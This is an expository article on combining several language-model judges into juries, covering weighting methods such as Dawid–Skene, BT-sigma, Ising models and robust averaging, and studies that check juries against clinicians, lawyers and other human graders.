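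Repeating a run did not expose the judge's errors either. In a later test, the judge's 33 unanimous predictions matched the outcomes no better than chance (kappa −0.10), although 33 predictions are too few to rule out some skill. An earlier run had also been unanimous in 31 of these cases, and it had picked the same page in all 31.

People did no better. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of A/B testing each predicted 50 outcomes. Their kappa was 0.53 with one another but −0.03 with the outcomes, and their n_eff was about 1.8. Experts and models seem to share beliefs about which designs work, and those beliefs didn't predict what visitors did. The errors of Kohli's human annotators were far more independent, perhaps because a pair of sentences contains most of what a reader needs to judge it, while a screenshot doesn't show how visitors will behave.

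Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells this kind of prediction. The results are mostly unfavorable to its product, which makes them easier to believe. But they concern business outcomes, and a judge that matches experts' opinions could still be useful to a team that wants to match those opinions.

### When averaging grades does help

Kohli's juries voted on labels. Averaging grades can work better because it cancels some of the random variation in each judge's scores. The clearest example is *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft Research. Three people and five models graded each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, using three rubrics. Task quality covers whether the answer meets requirements that a reader can check. Linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (whether the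 answer makes things up) depend more on the grader's judgment.

On the two rubrics that were more subjective, the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed much less with people. For linguistic acceptability, the average correlation was 0.36 between two people, 0.36 between two judges and 0.21 between a judge and a person. For hallucinations, the figures were 0.36, 0.35 and 0.24. For task quality, they were 0.47, 0.53 and 0.42, so the judges were much closer to people when there was something definite to check.

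To test juries, Mukherjee and colleagues averaged the scores of one to five judges and compared the result with the average of two people. They compared the third person with the same two people to get a fair human baseline. They report the results as angles, and the table converts these to approximate correlations, where higher is better:

| Rubric | One judge | Five judges | Unlimited judges (estimated) | One person |
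|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Averaging the judges helped on every rubric. On task quality, two judges were enough to beat one person. The average of five beat the best single judge on task quality (0.63 to 0.57) and on hallucinations, and at least roughly matched it on linguistic acceptability. These results favor juries considerably more than Kohli's do.

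But the gains shrank quickly, with each added judge helping only about 60% as much as the one before it. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate this pattern to estimate that no number of similar judges would match one person on the two subjective rubrics. For hallucinations, the remaining difference is tiny and could easily disappear with different judges. Still, a very large jury should be well ahead of a single person, because it has almost no random variation left and a single person has plenty. It falls short because the judges differ from human ratings in the same ways, and averaging can't remove those shared differences.

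These figures are correlations, so they don't show whether all the judges grade too generously. A team that uses the average grade to decide which answers to release would still need to check the grades themselves.

The judges differed from human ratings even more on a second dataset, of medical advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. When choosing the better of two answers, they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.45 but with people at only 0.13. Noisy human labels may explain part of that gap, because the dataset merges 15 annotators into a single set of labels and so has no baseline for how well people agree with one another.

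The size of the effect also depended on the language. In the first dataset, the average correlation between two judges was higher than the average correlation between a judge and a person by 0.23 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu. A team that works in several languages therefore needs human labels in each of them to check whether judges that agree with each other also agree with people.

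## Choosing and weighting the members of a jury

As the first section showed, equal votes can make a jury worse than its best member even when the members err independently. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two weaker judges are each right 70% of the time. All three are right on 44.1% of outputs, the strong judge and exactly one weaker judge on 37.8%, and only the two weaker judges on 4.9%. The majority is therefore right 86.8% of the time, compared with 90% for the strong judge alone.

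The best weights follow from Bayes' rule. Suppose good and bad outputs are equally common, and a judge is right with probability p on both. Its verdict then multiplies the odds in favour of that verdict by p / (1 − p), which is 9 for the strong judge and 2.33 for each weak one. If the strong judge passes an output and both weak judges fail it, the odds that it is good are 9 / (2.33 × 2.33), or about 1.65 to 1, so the jury should pass it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each judge's vote gets this weight:

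weight = log(p / (1 − p))

With natural logarithms, the strong judge's weight is 2.20 and each weak judge's is 0.85. The weak judges have a combined weight of 1.69, so they can never outvote the strong one. The jury's verdict always matches the strong judge's and is right 90% of the time.

This would change if the weaker judges were slightly more accurate or if there were more of them. Two judges who are each right 80% of the time have a combined weight of 2.77, enough to overrule the strong judge, and the jury is then right 92.8% of the time. Adding a third 70% judge to the original jury raises accuracy slightly, to 91.0%, because the three weak judges can overrule the strong one when they all agree.

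A judge whose TPR and TNR differ needs one weight for a pass and another for a fail. With a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.85, a pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by 0.90 / 0.15 = 6, while a fail multiplies the odds that it is bad by 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5. Before counting any votes, the jury should also start from the actual odds of a good output, which are 19 to 1 if 95% of outputs are good.

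When the labelled sample is small, these weights are very sensitive to a single judgment. A judge that is right on 18 of 20 labelled outputs gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right on 19 gets 2.94, and one that is right on all 20 gets an infinite weight. The weights are optimal only if the judges' errors are independent.

### Estimating the weights without labels

A team without human labels can estimate each judge's accuracy from the votes themselves, using a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method starts by assuming that the majority verdict on each output is correct, and measures each judge's error rates against those verdicts. It then uses the error rates to weight the votes and calculate the probability that each output is good. It measures the error rates again using these probabilities, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop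 changing.

Dawid–Skene estimation assumes that judges make independent errors, and it can weight them badly when they don't. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 80% of the time but always give the same verdict as each other. The two matching judges win every vote, so the provisional verdicts are always theirs. Measured against those verdicts, they look perfect and the best judge seems to be right only 74% of the time, so the method gives most of the weight to the two less accurate judges.

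### The majority label and the spread of opinion

A jury can be useful for estimating how much people disagree about a reply, as well as for picking a verdict. If 70 of 100 people would pass a reply and 30 would fail it, a team may want to know about that split. Li and colleagues tested whether the split among 32 judges matches the split among people.

They measured the squared difference between the two splits and asked how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. In the example, the expected squared error is 0.42 for one person and 0.42 / m for m people. If all 32 judges pass the reply, the jury gets the majority label right, but its squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A group of about 0.42 / 0.18 = 2.3 people would have the same expected squared error.

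Li and colleagues used the three inference datasets from Kohli's study and 1,000 public comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. The judges for the inference tasks included recent models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. A partly different set of 32 models judged the comments.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes on the majority label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 | 1.68 |
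| Human labels that match the spread equally well | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 | 1.49 |

On these tasks, asking four people would give a better measure of how contested an item is than asking all 32 models. Adding more models of the same kind would hardly help, since Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number would raise the inference figures only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66. As in Kohli's study, the judges gave a single label for each inference question and were given no definitions, so better instructions might bring their answers closer to people's.

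### Swapping strong members for less similar ones

When adding judges to a jury barely helps, replacing some of its members might. Suppose a jury's three members are each right 90% of the time but always make the same mistakes, so the jury is also right 90% of the time. Replacing two of them with judges that are right only 80% of the time, but make their mistakes independently, raises the jury's accuracy to 92.8%.

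Kohli found a hint of this by removing jury members one at a time. On MNLI, six of the nine removals made the jury more accurate. The largest gain, 1.3 points, came from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o. The 95% interval for that gain ran from 0.1 to 2.6 points, and it was the best result of nine removals, so some of it is probably luck.

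Li and colleagues searched much more widely. They began with the five or seven most accurate judges for each dataset and tried every way of replacing one or two of them, which gave 3,645 juries of five and 6,475 juries of seven. One search considered only juries that were more accurate than the original and picked the one whose members departed from the human labels in the most varied ways. Another simply picked the most accurate jury. The table shows accuracy in per cent for juries of five:

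| Dataset | Five most accurate judges | Most varied jury | Most accurate jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 73.25 | 74.05 | 74.25 |
| SNLI | 86.85 | 87.10 | 88.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 93.80 | 94.00 | 94.60 |
| Toxicity | 68.50 | 68.80 | 69.90 |

Across both jury sizes, the search for variety raised accuracy by 0.10 to 1.10 points. It replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. The new juries also matched the spread of human opinion better in every case.

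The gains in accuracy are less impressive than they look, because Li and colleagues scored the juries on the same items they had used to choose them. The search for variety could only pick a jury that was already ahead on those items, so a gain was guaranteed if any such jury existed. If two equally good juries differ in whether they are right on 5% of 1,000 items, luck alone typically separates their accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points, and the search had thousands of chances to find a jury that was ahead by luck.

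They also checked every possible jury of five or seven judges, which gives better evidence. At least 98.5% of the juries that beat the jury of the most accurate judges were also more varied than it. This suggests that similarity among the top judges makes a jury worse, even if the particular replacements wouldn't work as well on new items. It doesn't show that a varied jury beats the best single judge, because the comparison was only with a jury.

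Searching for variety takes far more labels than most teams have, because it uses the full spread of human opinion on each item. A team searching for accuracy needs only one trusted label per output, plus every candidate's verdict on the same outputs. But on a development set of 85 outputs, one output changes the score by 1.2 points, so a team couldn't reliably detect gains of this size.

Another way to choose members is by the information they add. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) measures this as how much a candidate's verdict reveals about the correct label once the other members' verdicts are known. If good and bad outputs are equally common, a judge that is right 90% of the time supplies 0.53 of the one bit needed to determine the label. Adding an exact copy of that judge contributes nothing, while adding an independent judge that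 is right 70% of the time contributes about 0.04 bits.

Extra information doesn't always improve the verdict. When the 70% judge disagrees with the 90% judge, the team should still follow the stronger one, but with less confidence. The weaker judge changes no verdicts, but it helps the team decide which outputs a person should check. Estimating this information also requires correct labels, and the number of possible vote patterns doubles with each added judge that votes pass or fail.

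### Weighting judges by their consistency

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates judges' reliability from pairwise comparisons, without human labels. Its method, BT-sigma, builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict which answer will win. An answer that scores 1 point higher than another has a 73% chance of beating it, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

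BT-sigma adds a number for each judge, sigma, and divides the score difference by it:

chance that a judge prefers answer i to answer j = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score i − score j) / sigma))

A judge with a sigma of 4 has only a 62% chance of preferring the better answer when the scores differ by 2. The method fits the scores and sigmas together to best explain all the judges' preferences. A judge whose preferences often contradict one another gets a large sigma and therefore has less influence on the ranking.

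Qian and colleagues tested eight small, now old, open models as judges of news summaries, chat replies and search passages. The table shows the Spearman correlation with human scores. "Equal votes" means averaging the judges' probabilities before fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The result for the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, also comes from a Bradley–Terry model, in whichever of two versions worked better for that judge.

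| Task | Equal votes | BT-sigma | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.494 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Chat replies | 0.585 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| Search passages | 0.453 | 0.469 | 0.453 |

BT-sigma did slightly better than equal votes every time, but it only matched Gemma on summaries and did worse than Gemma on chat replies. Gemma's chat score comes from the version that records only which answer won. Gemma scored 0.594 when probabilities were used, just below BT-sigma. The search result covers only seven questions, because Qian and colleagues dropped 14 where the judges' choices were close to random.

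The paper mainly compares BT-sigma with averaging each answer's chance of winning, which scored 0.452 on summaries. About four-fifths of BT-sigma's gain over averaging came from fitting a ranking, which a team can also do with one judge.

BT-sigma also rewards consistency, which isn't the same as agreement with people. Across the eight judges, estimated reliability correlated at about 0.9 with avoiding circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), but at about 0.7 with how well the judges matched people. A judge that always prefers the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent but biased majority could distort the ranking. The method also needs the probabilities behind each verdict, so they limit it to open models.

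### Protecting the average from a broken judge

When one judge stops working properly, it can distort the jury's mean score much more than the median. Suppose four judges grade an answer 78, 80, 81 and 83 out of 100, and a fifth refuses to grade it, which the software records as 0. The mean of the five scores is 64.4, but the median is 80.

A robust average is one that a few extreme values can't move far, and the median is the simplest example. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky apply robust averaging to juries whose members may refuse to answer, flatter the user or give every output the same grade. They show that one faulty judge can shift an ordinary mean by any amount, whereas their method tolerates faults in up to half the jury.

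The tests of RoPoLL used 13 judges and three benchmarks, with reference grades from people and GPT-4. Up to half of the grades were deliberately corrupted. Under some kinds of corruption, RoPoLL's error was 10 to 1,000 times smaller than the error from taking the mean. An improvement near the top of that range is hard to get when all grades fall within an ordinary grading scale, so some of the false grades were probably far outside the scale. A simple check for impossible grades would catch those.

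Three small judges, with 38 billion parameters between them, beat the best single judge, with 675 billion, when 30% of the grades were corrupted. This is a good reason to use a robust average if judges sometimes fail, but it doesn't show that the small jury is better when none do. Like a majority vote, a robust average can't correct a mistake that most members share.

### Discounting judges that share mistakes

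A jury has to treat agreement as weaker evidence when it comes from judges that tend to make the same mistakes. Amazon Science's *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, from August 2026, describes a way to do this without human labels. It works much like Dawid–Skene estimation, but it also uses an Ising model to estimate how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together after accounting for the correct label.

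The simpler version assumes that each pair of judges is linked as strongly on good outputs as on bad ones. It still produces a weighted vote, with weights that account for the overlap between judges. The fuller version lets the links differ between good and bad outputs, so whether judges agree is also evidence of an output's quality.

A contrived example shows how that can reverse a verdict. Suppose two judges both pass 20% of good outputs, both fail 10%, and disagree on 70%. On bad outputs, they both pass 30%, both fail 60%, and disagree on 10%. Each judge is better than chance, passing 55% of good outputs and only 35% of bad ones. A team that treated their votes as independent would take two passes as evidence that the output is good, but two passes are more common on bad outputs (30%) than on good ones (20%).

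Amazon's researchers tested ten judges on whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was factually correct. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the better version of their method for each task:

| Task | Equal votes | Weighted, assuming independence | Weighted, with links between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 79.2 |
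| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 |

Amazon Science describes these results as improvements of 9% to 14% over weighted voting, or 7 to 10 percentage points. These are the largest accuracy gains over ordinary voting among the methods here. But the reported results compare only ways of combining the same ten judges, so the best single judge might do as well. Equal votes also did little better than guessing on the summaries, about half of which were correct. A team that got that result would do well to read the disagreements and fix the judges' instructions before changing how it counts votes.

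The method also needs a lot of votes. With ten judges, Dawid–Skene requires estimating 21 numbers, while the fuller Ising model requires 111, including separate links for good and bad outputs between each of the 45 pairs of judges. The experiments used votes on 1,000 to 3,000 outputs. These outputs don't need human labels, but a team with only 200 would probably do better with the simpler version.

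Judges from the same company were usually more strongly linked than judges from different companies. The poster for *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, the paper behind Amazon's article, compares links within and between companies on each task for Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek models. The links within a company were stronger in eight of nine cases, though sometimes only slightly. On relevance, the average link was 0.400 between Anthropic models and 0.375 between models from different companies.

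### Separating quality from shared preferences

Judges may also make similar mistakes because they all respond to something other than quality, such as length or confident wording. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) calls these influences confounders and tries to separate them from quality using only the judges' scores.

The version for numerical grades first calculates how each pair of judges' scores are related after accounting for the other judges' scores. It then splits this pattern into direct links between a few judges and a small number of hidden factors that affect many of them. It treats the strongest hidden factor as quality and weights each judge by how closely its scores follow that factor. Another version, mainly for pass-or-fail verdicts and preferences, sorts the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between the groups, then measures how the groups' scores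 vary together.

CARE's weak point is its assumption that the strongest factor shared by the judges is quality. If most judges' scores depend more on length than on correctness, CARE will treat length as quality and give more weight to the judges that favour length most. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to check which factor represents quality.

CARE was tested on 12 datasets with 11 to 20 small open judges. On the six datasets with numerical grades, its error was 17% lower than that of a plain average. The advertised maximum reduction of 26.8% is relative to a majority vote on one dataset, which is a poor way to combine numerical grades. Relative to the average on that dataset, CARE reduced error by 9%.

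On all six of the other datasets, the version that sorts judges into groups beat a plain average, by 1 to 13 points. The version for numerical grades beat it on only three. On a dataset of human preferences between online replies, the numerical version scored 54.3%, compared with 63.4% for a plain average and 69.5% for the grouping version. Zhao and colleagues used 15% of each dataset to tune CARE's settings, so CARE had some help from labels, which a plain average doesn't need.

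CARE seems to reduce the influence of superficial changes. On a scale of 1 to 10, adding a fake citation to an answer changed its combined grade by a mean of 0.33 points when the judges' grades were simply averaged, and 0.23 with CARE. As with Amazon's method, though, the main results compare CARE only with other ways of combining the same judges. On Chatbot Arena comparisons, its better version matched users only 58% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. Better weights may not help a jury much when its members are this weak.

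### How much can better weights recover?

Kohli is sceptical that any weighting can make up for correlated errors. On the four datasets from the previous section, Dawid–Skene estimation raised the jury's accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% on AlphaNLI, but lowered it from 72.0% to 70.7% on MNLI and made almost no difference on the other two. Weighting each judge by its accuracy on labelled items raised the jury's accuracy by 0.2 points on MNLI and did not improve it on the other datasets. The improvement on AlphaNLI closed only 11% of the gap between the real jury and a simulated jury with independent errors, and neither method closed a larger share on any dataset.

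Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges' shared errors, not in how a team combines their votes. But weighting by accuracy was a weak test of this, because it gives the judges nearly equal votes. Four judges that are each right 91% of the time would have a total weight of 3.64, and would lose to five that are right 75% of the time, with a total of 3.75. With logarithmic weights, the totals would be 9.3 and 5.5, so the four strong judges would win. The near-equal weights probably explain why the accuracy-weighted jury scored exactly the same as the equally weighted one on both two-way tasks.

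The 11% limit therefore applies only to the weighting methods Kohli tested. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a form of weighting, and the best single judge closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Choosing the best judge on the same items used to measure its performance inflates these figures only slightly.

Kohli also tried weights based on the correlations between judges' errors. These weights closed about 21% of the gap on RewardBench, which works out to an accuracy of about 94.1%, below the best judge's 95.5%. On AlphaNLI, they did worse than equal votes. The weights depend on estimates of 36 correlations among the nine judges, and small errors in those estimates can change the weights a lot.

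Kohli expects CARE to face the same limit but didn't test it, and Amazon's results suggest that modelling the links between judges can achieve more than the older methods did. A team with human labels can test whether a weighted jury beats the best single judge on its own task. It can fit the weights on some of the labels and compare the two on the rest.

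## Juries checked against clinicians and lawyers

Doctors and lawyers are expensive graders, so a team that needs their judgment has few labels for finding and tuning a single judge. A jury could spare the team much of that work, but studies that checked juries against specialist labels had mixed results. Some juries clearly beat their best member, while others only matched it. Much of the difference seems to depend on how evenly matched the members were and whether they graded too harshly or too generously.

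### Yes-or-no questions about health

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) tested judges on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, such as delusions or hallucinations. They turned case descriptions from the clinical literature into 16 first-person messages and had four models reply to each. With three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists, they wrote seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a reply validates the delusion. Two people applied every criterion to all 64 replies, making 448 verdicts each. They agreed with a kappa of 0.80 and discussed their disagreements to reach a consensus.

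Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75 with the consensus, a 32B Qwen model 0.68 and Kimi K2 0.56. The majority vote of the three scored 0.74, which was better than the average of its members (0.66) but a few verdicts out of 448 behind Gemini alone. Reese and colleagues suggest that the two weaker judges lowered the jury's score. This is plausible, because the vote differs from Gemini's verdict only when Qwen and Kimi both disagree with it. When they outvoted Gemini, they corrected about as many mistakes as they introduced.

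The human baseline of 0.80 makes Gemini look closer to human performance than it was, because the baseline measures the two raters' agreement with each other, not with the consensus. If each rater's verdict became the consensus in about half of their disagreements, each rater had a kappa of about 0.90 with the consensus. That figure is inflated, though, because the raters' own verdicts helped form the consensus.

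Neither rater had clinical training, so the study is evidence that a judge can apply clinicians' criteria roughly as a briefed layperson would, but not that the judge would agree with a psychiatrist.

A jury did better in a study that used physicians' labels. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026), physicians picked three key facts, such as a new diagnosis, that a hospital discharge summary must include for each of 30 patients. Seven physicians and a jury of ten judge models then decided whether AI-written summaries contained each fact. On one system's summaries, the jury's majority vote had a kappa of 0.81 with the physicians' majority vote. A single physician, compared with the other six, averaged 0.67. On a second system's summaries, the jury scored 0.75, only 0.02 above a single physician.

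Grolleau and colleagues say that the jury agreed with the physicians substantially better than any individual judge did. This is one of the clearer results in favour of juries. However, their text doesn't give the individual judges' scores, so we can't tell how large the gain was or how evenly matched the ten judges were. The jury's lead over a single physician is also uncertain. Even on the first system's summaries, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.01 to 0.29.

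A single judge can also reach this level of agreement. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, one judge sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into the same four categories that physicians used, and its kappa with the physicians was 0.852. The tasks differ, so this doesn't show that one judge is better than a jury of ten.

### The gain on German law exams

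The largest reported gain over a jury's best member in these fields comes from *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), which tested 27 models as graders of German law exams. The exams use a scale from 0 to 18, with a pass mark of 4. Research assistants had graded 71 take-home answers to a criminal-law case, which averaged about 6,600 words. A course instructor had graded 16 answers to a public-law case, written under exam conditions. Assistants who used the instructor's rubric reached a QWK of 0.911 with the instructor, but the criminal-law exam has no human baseline.

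Al Zubaer and colleagues formed one jury from three small open models and another from three large ones. They combined the grades by taking either the median or the lowest of the three. The table shows QWK with the expert grades when the prompt included both a rubric and a sample solution:

| Jury and subject | Members alone | Median of the three | GPT-5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, criminal law | 0.282, 0.306, 0.336 | 0.365 | 0.599 |
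| Small models, public law | 0.506, 0.712, 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| Large models, criminal law | 0.277, 0.347, 0.453 | 0.467 | 0.599 |
| Large models, public law | 0.785, 0.787, 0.790 | 0.881 | 0.911 |

The median helped most when the members were evenly matched. The large models were almost tied in public law, and their median beat the best of them by 0.09. In criminal law, one large model was well ahead of the others, and the median beat it by only 0.014. The small models were least even in public law, where the median did slightly worse than the best member. This pattern fits the near tie in the psychosis study, but it rests on only four comparisons and very few scripts. With 16 scripts, a QWK of 0.88 has a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.96.

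The gain of 0.15 came from taking the lowest grade instead of the median. With this rule, the small jury's QWK in criminal law was 0.488, compared with 0.336 for its best member. This was the largest gain among 32 comparisons (two juries, two rules, four prompts and two subjects), so luck probably contributed. The jury's QWK also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.077, about half the gain.

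Most of the gain probably came from correcting the judges' severity, which is how harshly a judge grades on average compared with people. On 34% of the criminal-law scripts, all three judges graded at least two points above the expert. Taking the lowest of the three grades makes the jury harsher. If three judges' grades for a script vary randomly around the same average with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest is about 2.5 points below that average.

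QWK rewards this kind of correction even if the judge gets no better at telling good scripts from bad ones. If a judge's grades have the same standard deviation s as the expert's and are b points too high on average, then approximately:

QWK = correlation × 2s² / (2s² + b²)

The criminal-law grades had a standard deviation of about 3.6. With that spread, a judge that correlates with the expert at 0.50 but grades three points too high has a QWK of about 0.37. Subtracting three points from every grade raises the QWK to 0.50, a gain nearly as large as the reported one, without a second judge. A team with some labelled scripts should try this before building a jury. Subtracting a fixed amount is also safer than always taking the lowest grade, which can overcorrect. In public law, taking the lowest grade put 37.5% of the scripts at least two points too low, although QWK still rose to 0.829.

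GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.565 and 0.884) each agreed with the experts better than either jury did in both subjects. The pooled models tracked examiners more closely only than the single models in the jury, though a later paper by the same team, *GPBAM* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), describes the exam study as showing this for any single model. The juries are still useful for a law faculty that can't send students' scripts to an outside company, because it can run open models on its own computers.

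Human examiners differ in severity too. According to the *GPBAM* paper, when many examiners regraded the same law answers, the harshest and the most generous grades for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average. A correction fitted to one examiner's labels may therefore make the judge too harsh or too generous by another examiner's standards.

### Judges that lean in opposite directions

Averaging judges' scores cancels errors in severity only if some judges are too harsh and others too generous. If three judges score one, two and three points too high, their average is still two points too high. A study of European Court of Human Rights cases, in which judge models scored legal reasoning, shows how the errors can cancel.

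Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, had GPT-5.4 assess whether states had violated the right to freedom of expression. Three senior law students, trained in the court's case law, compared 60 of these assessments, from 22 cases, with the court's own reasoning. They graded from 1 to 5 how comprehensively the model had handled each of four legal steps, such as whether the restriction was lawful, and gave a 0 if a step was missing. They also graded the conciseness of the whole assessment. Three judges did the same. The table shows each judge's Spearman correlation with the students' average grade and how far its grades were above or below it:

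| Judge | Comprehensiveness: correlation | Comprehensiveness: gap | Conciseness: correlation | Conciseness: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 | −0.26 | 0.24 | −0.54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 | −0.05 | 0.28 | +0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | −0.01 | 0.23 | +0.01 |

On conciseness, Claude's scores were half a point too low and DeepSeek's were almost half a point too high, so the average of those two judges and GPT-5.5 would be only 0.03 points too low. GPT-5.5 alone was just as close, but a team without human labels wouldn't know to pick it.

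The correlations were weak for every judge. On comprehensiveness, the judges agreed with one another much more than the students did. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure like kappa that works for any number of graders, was 0.41 among the judges and 0.09 among the students. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern that models share, not with human judgment.

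The students' low alpha makes this hard to establish. Their grades were mostly 4s and 5s, and on comprehensiveness they were within a point of one another 87% of the time, so there was little variation to agree on. Noisy labels also limit how well any judge can score. If we take 0.09 as the reliability of one student's grade, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or about 0.23. Even a perfect judge would then correlate with that average at only about 0.48, the square root of 0.23. GPT-5.5's 0.33 looks considerably better against that limit. The judges may share a bias or may have noticed real differences that the students graded alike, and we can't tell which from these labels.

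Raina and colleagues don't report how well the three judges' average grade correlated with the students' grades, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the judges' grades have similar spreads, then:

correlation of the average = mean correlation with people × √n_eff

Here n_eff is the effective number of votes, calculated from the correlation between the judges' grades instead of their errors. Using alpha for that correlation gives an n_eff of 1.65 on comprehensiveness and an estimate of 0.24 × √1.65, or about 0.31, roughly the same as GPT-5.5 alone. On conciseness, where the judges' alpha was only 0.08, the estimate is 0.40, well above the best judge's 0.28. That is probably too high, because alpha counts differences in severity as disagreement, and the grades may correlate at more than 0.08. Still, averaging should help more on conciseness than on comprehensiveness, because the judges'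 errors seem to overlap less.

The choice of judge made no difference to the study's main comparison, which was between three prompts given to GPT-5.4. All three judges and all three students ranked the prompts in the same order for overall quality.

### Agreement after removing severity

A study can also remove differences in severity before it measures agreement, which makes a jury look better if its grades are consistently too high or too low. Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) did this when they checked the jury for *MedHELM*, their Stanford benchmark of medical tasks. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B each graded answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the jury's score was the average of the nine grades. Twenty clinicians graded 56 answers the same way, with at least two clinicians per answer.

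Bedi and colleagues rescaled each grader's scores to have the same average and spread. They calculated the intraclass correlation, which measures how much of the variation in scores reflects differences between answers that the graders agree on. It was 0.47 between the jury and the clinicians and 0.43 between pairs of clinicians. These figures estimate the reliability of two graders' average, so they are higher than the equivalent ordinary correlations, which are about 0.31 and 0.27.

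The jury's small lead doesn't show that it is better than a clinician. The 95% interval for the jury's score ran from 0.10 to 0.69. The comparison also favoured the jury, because it set an average of three judges against an average of clinicians, while the human baseline compared one clinician with another. The results also differed by task. On answers to patients' questions, the jury scored 0.63 and the clinicians 0.52, but on clinical notes the jury scored 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46. BERTScore, an automatic measure of how close a text's meaning is to a reference answer's, reached 0.44 overall, almost the same as the jury.

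Neither this version nor the one published in Nature Medicine, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2026), reports in its main text how well any single judge agreed with the clinicians. MedHELM therefore provides no evidence that a jury agrees with clinicians more than its best member does. The published version shows that the judges differed in severity, with average accuracy grades from 3.91 to 4.36. It also tested seven three-judge juries, whose scores had an average correlation above 0.85. This suggests that the choice of members mattered little for ranking models, although many of these juries presumably shared members.

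Grading every answer too high or too low by the same amount doesn't change their ranking, so removing severity is reasonable for a leaderboard. Removing it would be a mistake for a hospital that wanted to release only answers graded 4 or higher, because a jury that graded every answer a point too high would let through many that the hospital's clinicians would grade 3.

On yes-or-no questions, a judge's severity affects only borderline cases, and a majority vote can balance it too. If a strict, a moderate and a lenient judge rank the replies in the same order but have different thresholds for a pass, the majority verdict is always the moderate judge's. The jury then protects against choosing a judge that is too strict or too lenient, but it can't do better than the moderate judge.

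### How much the criteria leave open

In the psychosis study, the jury's kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.97 depending on the criterion, a much larger difference than that between the best and worst judges overall. The highest figure was for whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. That criterion lists who counts as a professional, such as a doctor or a helpline, and who doesn't, such as friends or a support group. Gemini already matched the consensus perfectly on this criterion, so the jury could not improve on it.

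The jury's lowest kappa, 0.34, was for whether a reply encouraged, embellished or expanded on the delusion, or gave advice in line with it. This was no higher than the lowest kappa of any single judge on any criterion. Judges and raters can interpret this criterion differently. For example, a reply that mentions the distress of being watched counts as expanding on the delusion if the user never mentioned being watched. Splitting the criterion into separate questions might help more than adding judges.

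On the law exams, better instructions also helped more than a jury did. In criminal law, GPT-5's QWK was 0.309 with a bare instruction, 0.392 with task instructions and the sample solution, 0.557 with task instructions and the rubric, and 0.599 with all three. The rubric was shorter than the solution, but it specified how many points each element was worth. The newer GPT-5.1 did worse with the added information, scoring 0.181 with the bare instruction and 0.086 with all three.

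The juries needed good instructions too, because combining grades doesn't supply missing information about how the expert awards points. With the bare instruction, the small jury didn't beat its best member in either subject. With the sample solution but no rubric, it gained nothing in criminal law, and the large jury gained nothing in public law.

The two Stanford studies suggest that narrower questions also make human labels more consistent. Clinicians who graded answers from 1 to 5 in MedHELM agreed only weakly, while physicians who checked for specific facts in discharge summaries had an average kappa of about 0.7 with their colleagues. But a narrow question can miss other problems. For example, a summary may include all three chosen facts but leave out a drug allergy that wasn't one of them.
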